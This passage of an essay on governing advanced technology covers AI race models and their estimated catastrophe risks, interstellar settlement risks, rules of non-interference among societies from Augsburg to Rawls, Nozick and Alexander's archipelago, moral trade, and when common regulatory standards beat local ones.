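When the advantage is large, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When it is small, each country does best by matching the other, so both would keep to a moratorium out of self-interest if each trusted the other to do the same. With these numbers, racing is always better if *W* is above 0.4, and pausing is always better if it is below about 0.12.

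*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading AI gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they slow to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

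Danger can encourage restraint. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 4 percent a year if both race and by 2 percent if both move at the pace of safety research. If racing also brings a constant 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything, racing and slowing down are equally profitable on average. At any higher risk, the companies would earn more by slowing down together, even if they cared nothing about the rest of the world. But each would still be tempted to race while the other slowed down.

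Secrecy makes that temptation stronger, because a company that can hide an unreleased system for some time can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because nobody in their model can react. Information therefore seems dangerous when rivals can only use it to see how close the race is, but helpful when they can use it to check that others are keeping to a slower pace.

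In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much competition matters by modeling laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the added danger.

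| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan keeps the total danger the same for any number of laboratories working at the same pace, much as in the example of the hundred laboratories sharing one set of experiments. The increase in the table therefore comes entirely from laboratories working faster when they have more rivals. If each new laboratory added its own danger instead, the total risk would still rise with the number of laboratories in the cases Gan calculated.

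These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three laboratories would race at the speed in that scenario. Comparing the rows is more informative than reading any one row, but the comparison also depends on the assumptions.

In the model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan also expects this accord to have little effect on speed, because it requires safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. That same month, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree among themselves on a slower pace.

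Gan finds that publishing every discovery immediately and in full would also end the race. No laboratory could get ahead, so each would slow to the pace of the common rule. But publication would give the discoveries to foreign rivals and anyone else able to use them. If those discoveries made mass killing easy, publishing them would create a Type 1 vulnerability.

Most of this research concerns two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models the race as a contest between the United States and China, but notes that companies and smaller states may be racing too. A promise between two rivals is easier to check than one among twenty, so two-player results may be too optimistic for a world of many powers.

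Experiments with people support one part of the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A related study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), describes such a game, in which a company moves one step per round by developing safely, at a cost, or one and a half steps by developing unsafely, which raises its risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize. A company two steps behind a safe rival needs four unsafe rounds to catch up. Language models also played in this study, and their strategies were more extreme than people's.

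In this game, an unsafe company endangers mainly itself. The results are good evidence that people take risks to catch up, but they do not show how people behave when a mistake would also destroy their rivals. That shared danger gives Fudenberg and Koh's companies a reason to slow down.

### Independent star systems

Settling other planets would protect humanity well against extinction from an asteroid or a nuclear war on Earth, because the other settlements would survive. But Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that it would eventually make extinction more likely, because some disasters might spread through a whole galaxy.

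One possibility is a self-replicating machine that travels from star to star and destroys whatever life it finds. Another is *vacuum decay*. According to some theories, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a powerful enough experiment might trigger a shift to a more stable one. The shift would spread at the speed of light, altering the laws of physics so that nothing could survive. Any of millions of independent civilisations could cause such a disaster by accident or on purpose. If each has even a tiny chance of doing so every century, a disaster is nearly certain eventually.

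Toby Ord argues that if people settled 100 billion star systems, they would face as much of this kind of risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. To keep the risk for the whole galaxy below 1 percent per century, the risk in each system would have to be below one in 10 trillion per century.

Ord also notes that founding settlements makes people safer at first. In the next table, each settlement is assumed to have a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys only that settlement, and a 0.1 percent chance of starting one that destroys every settlement.

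| Settlements | Chance that nobody survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

With these invented numbers, three settlements are safest, and each one beyond that adds more danger than protection. The same trade-off applies to countries on Earth, where a famine or a failed government usually stays local but an engineered virus would not.

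The simplest objection to Stone's argument is that disasters on this scale may be impossible. Cosmic rays collide with far more energy than any particle accelerator can produce, and the universe has survived billions of years of such collisions. That is good evidence that present experiments are safe, but not that a civilisation could safely use the energy of a whole star. Stone has put the chance that the dangers are real at between 20 and 70 percent, and the conclusion that disaster is nearly certain applies only if they are.

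Another objection is that some settlers could flee too fast for any disaster to reach them. But when two spacecraft leave in opposite directions, their speed relative to each other is less than the sum of their speeds. If each travels at 0.7 times the speed of light, their relative speed is only 0.94 times the speed of light, so light from one still reaches the other.

If a craft travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light left 1,000 years before vacuum decay began at its starting point, the decay would take 99,000 years to catch it. Only the expansion of the universe could protect the travellers permanently, and that would take about 20 billion years. Slower dangers, such as hostile machines, would be easier to outrun.

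Some people expect a superintelligent AI to govern space before anyone settles another star. If it controlled every settlement, there would no longer be many independent actors, so Stone's arithmetic would not apply. But such an AI would be a singleton, which carries a risk of permanent tyranny. Separate civilisations might also converge on similar values and refuse to run the dangerous experiments, but every one of them would have to refuse, which makes restraint a weakest-link good.

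Stone would ban interstellar travel until people understand the dangers and know how to govern a galaxy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has made a similar argument about Mars, where a self-sufficient colony might drift culturally from Earth and stop taking its instructions. A ban would at least be easier to enforce now than later, because very few countries can launch anything beyond Earth's orbit and none can yet send people to another star.

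## How rules of non-interference would work

Societies that do not want a common ruler can still agree to leave one another's internal affairs alone. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire tried this in 1555, after decades of religious conflict. Under the Peace of Augsburg, each prince decided whether his territory would be Lutheran or Catholic, and the others promised not to fight him over it. Subjects who disliked his choice could sell their property and leave with their families. The peace held for 63 years, until the Thirty Years' War.

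The Peace of Augsburg was weakest where its terms had gaps. It did not protect Calvinists, who later came to power in several territories. Catholics and Protestants disagreed about whether a bishop who converted could keep the lands he ruled. By the early 1600s their quarrels had also paralysed the imperial institutions that were supposed to settle disputes.

A rule of non-interference has to specify which societies it protects, what counts as interference, which spillovers end the protection, whether members may leave, and who enforces it. The main proposals differ on all five points.

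### Rules between states

Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter gives the organisation no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". This limits only the organisation, but Article 2(4) bans members from using or threatening force against each other, and customary international law forbids some other kinds of coercion. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken this customary law by arming and training rebels in Nicaragua, but not by cutting off trade. Yet losing trade with its main customer might put more pressure on a poor country than foreign-backed rebels would.

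Article 2(7)'s protection of domestic matters has an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII of the Charter. As the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains, that chapter lets the Security Council determine for itself that a threat to the peace exists and respond with sanctions or force. South Africa's government insisted for decades that apartheid was a domestic matter. In 1977 the Council called the country's purchases of weapons a threat to peace and banned all states from selling it arms. The Council can therefore decide to override the protection, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision. The Charter does not mention a right to leave one's country. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights included one in 1948, but no other country has to admit people who leave.

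Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, would protect fewer societies. He writes of "peoples" instead of states because states have traditionally claimed a right to go to war for their own interests and to treat their populations as they like. Rawls denies them both rights. He asks what rules the representatives of peoples would choose if they did not know how large or rich their own people was. His answer is a list of eight principles:

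- Peoples are free and independent.
- They keep their treaties.
- They are equal parties to their agreements.
- They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
- They fight only in self-defence.
- They honour human rights.
- They observe limits on how they fight.
- They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

Rawls argues that a people can be "decent" without being liberal, and that other peoples should leave a decent people alone. His example is an imaginary country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions are free to worship. A government that seriously violates human rights loses this protection, and other peoples may condemn it, impose sanctions or, in grave cases, invade. Rawls wants them to act through a confederation because he shares Kant's fears about a world government. Decent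 peoples must let their members emigrate, but every people may limit immigration. Rawls accepts that a right to leave may be useless to someone whom no country will admit, and compares it to the right to marry, which does not guarantee anyone a spouse.

*The Law of Peoples* leaves open who decides which peoples are decent. In practice, the peoples already accepted as liberal or decent would probably decide which others qualify. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* objects that societies outside this group have no representatives when the principles are chosen, including "burdened" societies, which may be badly governed only because they are poor.

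### Communities that people may leave

Other proposals protect communities much smaller than states and rely on members being able to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick lists some forty people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and finds it incredible that one kind of society could be best for all of them. Even if there were a best society, he argues, people are too complicated for anyone to design it in advance. He prefers what he calls a *filter*, in which anyone may found a community, and people try out different ones and leave or change those they dislike. A failed design can be tried again when conditions change, whereas evolution cannot easily bring back a mutation that has died out.

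A community in this framework can be communist, monastic or strict in any other way, as long as its members stay voluntarily. Thousand Nations' *the framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) sets out Nozick's distinction between utopians who would force their vision on everyone, those who would only try to persuade others, and those who just want their own community to exist. Only those who would use force have to reject the framework. Nozick wants a minimal state to police it. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, this state stops communities from attacking each other and protects each person's right to leave.

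Chandran Kukathas wants even less authority at the top. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he pictures a free society as a sea with many islands, each an association that people may join or leave. No single authority creates or controls the whole. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the members make the rules and can enforce them, and that those who will not comply must leave or be expelled. In this theory, freedom of association matters even to people who do not value freedom, because it lets them live by their own beliefs. *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) notes that Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out a role for the state.

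The most detailed version is fictional. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals a chain of unknown islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Some conservatives start a community that shows only wholesome films, and campaigners for social justice start one that forbids slurs. People who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave out open boxes of doughnuts. A united government, UniGov, keeps the peace among them.

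| Version | Whom it protects | What counts as interference | What ends the protection | Whether members may leave | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | States | Force, and UN action on domestic matters | A threat to the peace | Not covered | The Security Council |
| Rawls | Liberal and decent peoples | Coercion from outside | Aggression or grave abuse of human rights | Yes, if another people admits them | Peoples acting together |
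| Nozick | Voluntary communities | Force, but not persuasion | Attacking others or holding members captive | Yes | A minimal state |
| Kukathas | Any association | Outsiders imposing their standards | Slavery, or coercing people to stay | Yes, but without help | No single authority |
| Alexander | Any founding group | Force, pollution and unwanted media | Harming other communities or blocking exit | Yes, with free transport | UniGov |

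### Why Alexander's islands need a government

At first, UniGov's only task is to stop the islands from going to war, and each island pays towards an army to do this. But one island's carbon emissions may damage the others, so UniGov limits emissions and uses the army against islands that refuse to comply. It also stops communities from broadcasting films or ideas to neighbours who do not want them.

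Suppose a girl born into a Christian community grows up to be an atheist and a lesbian. UniGov keeps an embassy nearby where she can ask for a free flight out, and it will burn down the city if anyone tries to stop her. Since a child may not know that she can leave, UniGov also regulates how parents raise children and sends a teacher to every community to describe the alternatives. It taxes parents who move to an island with excellent schools and leave once their children have grown up to avoid the taxes that pay for those schools. It also runs a capital city that admits anyone.

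UniGov has the only army that matters, collects taxes, limits pollution and supervises every childhood, though Alexander says it does very little. It would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The archipelago would have great variety and many local rule-makers, but it would not be a plural order, and whoever captured UniGov would control every island.

The islands could not easily do without a third party to decide disputes. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl asks to leave her island. Her parents say that a neighbouring island's broadcasts have misled her, and the neighbours say that her parents are holding her prisoner. Both islands may sincerely accept the rule of non-interference and still disagree about whether someone has broken it. Without a third party, each island judges its own case, a situation Kant called a condition of war.

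Leaving each community to protect its members' right to leave is no more promising. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) examine the philosopher Michael Otsuka's version, in which even a theocracy must educate its children well enough to choose another life and succeed in it. Otsuka admits that this could threaten the community's survival. Its leaders would then have reasons of conscience as well as self-interest to stop providing that education. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that some central power must enforce the right to leave. They ask how such an archipelago differs from an ordinary liberal state that tolerates illiberal groups.

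The rules also depend on what counts as harm. Alexander proposed the archipelago because people can describe almost anything, from large fizzy drinks to gay marriage, as an indirect harm to others, and such arguments never end. Separation settles many of them, because people who object to something can live where nobody does it. But UniGov still has to decide which emissions and broadcasts harm the neighbours, so some of the arguments would return as disputes between islands.

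A common authority may also use its power against people who leave. In 1850 the American federal government passed a law requiring free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Thousands then went on to Canada, where the law did not apply. Protecting exit requires an authority strong enough to enforce it, but in this case the federal government helped slaveholders instead, and a separate jurisdiction protected the people who had escaped.

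### Members who cannot leave

Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village who has never wanted another life. Nobody would stop her from leaving, so he considers her free, even if she does not know that leaving is possible. Baccarini and Perhat answer with Meliha, who lives in a similar village and hates it. She stays only because she does not know that women live differently elsewhere. Even if she found out, she might not survive the journey, and she has no skills that would earn her a living elsewhere. No one is coercing Meliha to stay, but she is not living according to her conscience, which Kukathas's theory is supposed to protect.

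The two women look the same to an outsider because neither leaves. About 85 percent of Amish children later join the church, but that figure alone doesn't separate those who are content from those who see no alternative. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that only one of the three children in the case had told the court what she wanted.

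The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that the people who most need the right to leave a group are the least able to use it. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and grow up believing that they should obey. In Hirschman's terms, they lack "voice" within the group as well as "exit" from it, because nobody takes seriously a threat to leave that they obviously cannot carry out.

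Money can also keep people from leaving a group. The Hutterites hold all property in common, and in the 1960s a colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church. The men sued for a share of the farm they had worked on for years, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in 1970. One judge dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion. The political theorist Brian Barry thought that states should distinguish between the kinds of losses people face when they leave. In his view, states cannot prevent the loss of a comforting faith, and former friends have a right to stay away, but a group should not be able to take away someone's livelihood.

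Kukathas replies that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's wages gives the worker more to lose by quitting, and nobody calls that coercion. This reply does not resolve Meliha's case, because her community made leaving dangerous by keeping her ignorant, whereas the employer only made staying more attractive.

Kukathas's better argument is that a state should not be trusted to decide what is right for people with different moral standards. For this reason, he accepts that his theory leaves children "at the mercy of their groups" and would permit even the genital mutilation of girls. Canada's residential schools show why someone might take that view. The government and the churches took about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good, and thousands of them died. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and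 the Problem of Children* raises a milder form of this worry, that officials who set standards for every school will end up prescribing which opinions are correct. Nozick thought that children must learn about other ways of life, but did not explain how.

These are good reasons to limit what outsiders may do, but not to do nothing, since a group can be as cruel to children as a state can. Teaching a child to read and telling her that she may leave at eighteen is a much smaller intrusion than taking her away, though it would still change some communities and perhaps end a few.

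Adults may lose the option to leave even if no one breaks a rule. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes white residents who form an association to shun a black family and any white neighbour who refuses to join. Each resident is only choosing whom to associate with, but together they can create something close to apartheid. If such groups control a large enough area, the family may have nowhere to go.

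A person might also want to give up the right to leave. Cohen, in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*, argues that a liberal state should tolerate even someone's autonomous choice to become a slave. That would be risky for very long-lived people, because a promise made at twenty could bind someone for centuries.

### Grave wrongs behind borders

A strict rule of non-interference would have protected the Khmer Rouge, which governed Cambodia from 1975 to January 1979. Between one and a half and two million people died under its rule, about a quarter of the population, before Vietnam ended it by invading. Most governments condemned the invasion, and the UN General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat for years afterwards.

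Supporters of the rule can reply that Vietnam did not invade to save Cambodians. The Khmer Rouge had been raiding Vietnamese villages, so even a narrow exception for self-defence would have allowed some response. Interventions that claim to save lives can turn out badly. NATO bombed Libya in 2011 under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, and the country then fell into years of civil war. Rawls's exception for grave cases seems better than no exception, but powerful states will be tempted to call a case grave when they have other reasons to invade.

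Some future victims may be unable to ask for help. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series, that many groups won their rights by protesting and organising, and that chickens cannot do this. Digital minds, if those can suffer, may also be unable to, because their makers could design them never to complain, or even to enjoy servitude that is nonetheless bad for them.

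None of the five versions deals with digital minds. Under the proposals that rely on exit, a digital mind would have to count as a member of the society rather than its property, and it would need a computer elsewhere to run on. If it left by sending a copy of itself abroad, the original would stay behind unless someone deleted it. Outsiders would also have trouble detecting abuse, since a data centre full of suffering programs looks like any other.

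### What crosses borders anyway

A society can keep out armies more easily than ideas. During the Cold War, most East Germans could watch West German television, and their government never managed to stop them. Nozick would allow this kind of influence because his framework permits persuasion. Alexander would let each island decide how much contact it wants. But people cannot choose a way of life they have never heard of, so his ban on unwanted media conflicts with his protection of exit. He resolves the conflict with the compulsory class, though this also exposes some islands to outside ideas they don't want.

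Advanced AI could make persuasion more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility of ideas so infectious that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them and then resist changing their mind again. If such ideas are possible, a society could use them to take over its neighbours without force, and a rule that permits all persuasion would not prevent this. But governments could use a rule against dangerous ideas to censor their critics. Limits on the method of persuasion, such as a ban on secretly using AI to manipulate foreigners, would be harder to abuse than limits on the content.

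Technologies cross borders too. If a company publishes the full parameters of an AI model, people everywhere can run it, including in countries that have banned it. The company has not interfered with those countries in the usual sense, but it has overridden their decision. Engineered organisms can also spread on their own into countries that have banned them. As such technologies become more powerful, fewer choices remain internal to one society, so a rule that covers only internal affairs gives less protection.

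### Bargaining instead of interfering

People who object to another society's practice can offer it something in return for stopping, which philosophers call *moral trade*. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 to give up the slave trade. Spain's ban was supposed to take full effect in 1820, but smugglers took enslaved Africans to Cuba for decades afterwards, often with the help of Spanish officials.

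MacAskill and Moorhouse think such bargains are the most likely way to reach a very good future, because they do not expect people to come to share the same values. Today's moral agreement may exist mostly because people have not thought for long, just as two people who start walking from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be anywhere after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think much present agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once everyone has plenty of these, people will disagree about what to do with them.

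Groups gain most from a trade when they want different things. Suppose there are a hundred galaxies, and two groups each own half of every one. Group A wants an ordinary pleasant life and cares only about the Milky Way. Group B wants as much happiness as possible and does not mind where. If A takes the whole Milky Way and B takes the other ninety-nine galaxies, each gets almost everything it wants.

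| Situation | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A cares only about the Milky Way, and they split every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| A cares only about the Milky Way, and they trade | 100 | 99 |
| Both want every galaxy, and each keeps fifty | 50 | 50 |
| Both want every galaxy, and B gives in to a threat | 70 | 30 |
| Both want every galaxy, and A carries out the threat | 45 | 0 |

In the third row, both groups want as many galaxies as they can get for incompatible purposes, so neither gains from trade. Similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that both value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes, though, a shared project satisfies both sides. If one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they can create people who have both.

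The last two rows show the effect of a threat. A demands twenty of B's galaxies. If B refuses, A will fill five of its own with something that B considers ten times as bad as a good galaxy is good, such as animals in pain. A can therefore cancel the value of everything B has achieved by using a tenth of its own galaxies. B could resolve never to give in, so that A would gain nothing by threatening, but B would lose everything if A did not believe it.

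A rule of non-interference might not help B, because A would carry out the threat inside its own borders. To protect B, the rule would have to forbid extortion as well as invasion. Someone would then have to judge whether A is mistreating animals to put pressure on B or because it does not care about them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth. Little public writing exists on the subject, partly because publishing might make threats more likely. They are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent threats while being stable and acceptable to everyone. They point out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who are. Superintelligent AI might make contracts impossible to break, which would have helped Britain with Spain, but it might also make threats more believable.

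Even so, the possibility of trade made MacAskill more hopeful. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential value. He now says 5 to 10 percent. Trade could also help digital minds. If treating them well takes few resources, a minority who care about them could offer everyone else something in return for doing it. But that minority needs something to offer, so moral trade works badly if a few people hold all the power and none of them cares about digital minds.

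### Settlements light-years apart

Distance might protect societies from interference even without an agreement. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so someone there who sent a question to Earth would wait more than eight years for an answer. A crew with a failing air supply could not wait that long for instructions. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, concludes that such delays may force interstellar missions to make some decisions for themselves.

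Current space law works against non-interference. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all spacefaring states have joined, forbids any state to claim territory in space. But a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects and people it launches, must supervise its private companies there, and may inspect other states' installations if it lets them inspect its own. A settlement around another star would therefore begin under the jurisdiction of a country on Earth, with no right to be left alone. Haqq-Misra doubts that anyone could supervise or inspect such a settlement in practice.

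Enforcing any rule at that range would be extremely slow. Suppose a settlement ten light-years away starts torturing people. The news takes ten years to arrive, and a fleet then sets out at once. The table ignores the time the fleet would need to speed up and slow down, and assumes the settlement can see it leave.

| Speed of the fleet, compared with light | Time from the first crime to the fleet's arrival | Warning for the settlement |
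|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 years | 90 years |
| 50% | 30 years | 10 years |
| 99% | 20 years | 37 days |

At the lowest speed, the victims and the criminals might all be dead before anyone arrived. The settlement would also have had ninety years to prepare. If defence is so strong that conquering a settlement would take far more resources than it would gain, nobody has a reason to try. Non-interference would then hold without UniGov or a treaty.

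Only the barest form of the rule would enforce itself, though. The distance that protects a settlement from invaders would also keep out anyone who might rescue its people. They would have no embassy to flee to and would need a starship to leave. Uploads might be able to leave more easily, as a radio signal, but only if the settlement let them use the transmitter. Ideas and threats would also arrive by radio, however good the settlement's defences were.

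Strong offence would have the opposite effect. A one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as 108 megatons of TNT, about twice the largest bomb ever tested. Any ship fast enough to travel between stars in a human lifetime could therefore be a terrible weapon. Planets follow predictable paths and cannot dodge. An attack at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only weeks after the light from its launch, so even defenders looking in the right direction would have little warning.

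Destroying a settlement could thus be much easier than conquering it. A settlement might still deter attacks by hiding enough weapons to strike back, but it would have to know who had attacked, and an object that has coasted through space for decades may be hard to trace. If retaliation were unreliable, settlements that feared attack would have a reason to strike first. Non-interference would collapse, and the survivors might want a common authority even at the risk of tyranny. Disasters that can spread through a whole galaxy would be another reason to want a common authority.

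Rawls hoped that peoples who keep the rules for long enough will come to trust one another, so that peace no longer depends on a balance of forces. This trust would grow slowly between stars, where the latest news of a neighbour's behaviour may be a century old. Settlers would therefore do better to leave Earth with rules they already accept and a way to show that they are keeping them.

Maritime law grew largely out of what sailors and merchants already did, and Haqq-Misra thinks space law may develop in the same way. He does not expect a new treaty to supply rules of non-interference. No country able to launch spacecraft has ratified the Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have required states to share resources from space under an international regime. The United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because the convention created an authority over mining on the deep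 seabed.

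## When common standards do better than local ones

A rule of non-interference is little help when ordinary choices in one country unintentionally harm people in another. In the 1970s, for example, spray cans used in Belgium released gas that helped thin the ozone layer over Chile. A common standard can prevent such harm, but it also applies one rule to places that want different things. Whether it does better than local rules depends largely on how much harm crosses borders and how much the places disagree.

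### Oates's theorem

The economist Wallace Oates set out this trade-off in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His *decentralisation theorem* compares central and local provision of services such as parks. Suppose that central provision saves no money, that no benefits cross local borders, and that a central government would give every district the same amount. Local provision is then at least as good, because the same amount for all will be too much for some districts and too little for others. If benefits cross borders, each district ignores what its spending does for its neighbours, and central provision may be better.

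The same reasoning works for the strictness of regulation. Let *t* be the strictness a country would choose for its own sake, and *x* the strictness it adopts. Departing from *t* costs the country ½(*x* − *t*)², so small departures cost little and large ones a great deal. The country also gains *s* for each unit of average strictness in the others. Its welfare is

*W* = *s* × (average *x* elsewhere) − ½(*x* − *t*)²

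A country that decides alone sets *x* equal to *t*, because any extra strictness would help only the others. Average welfare is then *s* × *m*, where *m* is the average of *t*.

Under a common rule *x*, average welfare is *s* × *x* − ½(*x* − *m*)² − ½σ², where σ, the standard deviation of *t*, measures how much the countries' preferences differ. The best common rule is *m* + *s*. It beats local choice by ½(*s*² − σ²), so a common rule is better exactly when *s* is larger than σ.

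Countries could also agree that each will set its standard *s* units above its own preferred level. This coordinated rise beats local choice by ½*s*² and the best common rule by ½σ², because it adds as much protection as the common rule while preserving the differences between countries.

Suppose one country prefers a strictness of 3 and another prefers 7, so that the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

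| Spillover (*s*) | Best common rule | Average gain over local choice | Coordinated rise | Average gain over local choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.5 | 4 and 8 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 and 9 | +2 |
| 3 | 8 | +2.5 | 6 and 10 | +4.5 |

The averages don't show how each country fares. In the bottom row, the common rule makes the stricter country 14.5 better off and the laxer one 9.5 worse off, so the laxer country will refuse to join unless the stricter one pays it. Under the coordinated rise, each country gains 4.5.

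A coordinated rise requires knowing what each country would have done anyway, and every country has a reason to understate this so that others will ask less of it. A uniform rule is easier to write down and check.

### What the model leaves out

Either agreement needs enforcement. In the bottom row, each country could save 4.5 by returning to its own preferred level while still benefiting from the other's extra strictness.

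Officials may also get the common rule wrong. If they set it at 10.5 instead of 8, they turn the average gain of 2.5 into a loss of about 0.6. Local officials make mistakes too, but their mistakes may not all go in the same direction, and other countries can learn from them by comparing results, which they can't do when every country follows the same rule.

Oates's assumption that a central government treats every district alike is also questionable. A well-informed and well-meaning central government could give each district what suits it while accounting for spillovers between districts, and would then always do at least as well as local governments. The case for local choice therefore depends on how central governments behave in practice. They may know too little about each district, or a bare majority of representatives may look after their own districts and neglect the rest.

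Finally, a common rule might be laxer than the average of what countries would choose separately. If the two countries in the table agreed on a strictness of 4, every increase in *s* would make the agreement worse on average. The laxer country would lose more from its neighbour's drop from 7 to 4 than the stricter one would gain from its neighbour's rise from 3 to 4. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* reaches a similar result for public spending, finding that larger spillovers can strengthen the case for local control where local governments would spend more than the centre.

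### Arbitrage and the race to the bottom

The model assumes that people and firms stay where they are, so it leaves out *regulatory arbitrage*, which means choosing a jurisdiction for its weaker rules. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay by Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, compares the practice to early merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax.

Arbitrage can cancel the benefit of a strict law. Suppose a country's laboratories run 100 dangerous experiments a year, and a new law cuts the number to 40. If 30 of the other 60 move to a country where each is twice as risky, the total risk is the same as before.

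In a *race to the bottom*, governments go further and weaken their rules to keep or attract business. Each may regret the outcome, as the two rulers did when they cut taxes to compete for mobile income. The economist Jan Brueckner calls tax competition the "bad side" of decentralisation, the good side being that families can find a town that suits them, as Tiebout described.

There is good evidence that some firms move. In 2009 the United States made its air-quality standard for lead ten times stricter, while Mexico kept its old one. The economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that American exports of used car batteries to Mexico then rose sharply. Mexican recycling plants expanded, and the health of babies born within two miles of them worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away. A general change in Mexico is unlikely to explain this difference,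 since it would probably have affected both groups.

Evidence that governments respond by lowering their standards is strongest for taxes. The average corporate tax rate worldwide has fallen from about 40 percent in 1980 to less than 25 percent. But most rich countries tightened their environmental laws over the same decades, even as trade grew. For most industries, complying with those laws costs little compared with wages, energy and transport, so few firms have enough reason to leave. Lead recycling was unusual because the new standard was expensive to meet and used batteries are easy to ship.

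### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. Companies that sell in the European Union often follow its rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the *Brussels effect* in 2012. Bradford gives five conditions for this effect. The market must be too large to abandon, its regulators must be capable, and they must want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for other markets.

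The last condition is often decisive. Suppose a company sells 100 machines, 30 of them in Europe, and complying with the European rule costs 2 per machine. Following the rule everywhere costs 200. Following it only in Europe costs 60 plus the cost of running a second version, so the company will apply the rule everywhere only if that extra cost is more than 140.

Apple's phones fit this account. The EU's rule on charging ports applied to new phones from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the port on its new iPhones worldwide more than a year earlier. Facebook did the opposite with privacy. In 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect, it moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, so the law would not cover them. Companies can maintain separate privacy policies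 more easily than separate phone models, because a second policy takes little more than legal work and a second model needs another production line.

Governments also copy European law. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, for example, borrowed heavily from the EU's. This copying is harder to attribute to market pressure, since a government that wants a privacy law may use the European one simply because it is already available.

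An AI developer can label images or switch off a feature in one country at little cost, but training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive. European rules about training data or safety testing before release are therefore more likely to spread to other countries than rules about labels or features. Rules that companies must meet to sell in a market have the least effect on a model that a company never sells there and uses only for its own research.

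### How countries enforced the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators until scientists discovered that they destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

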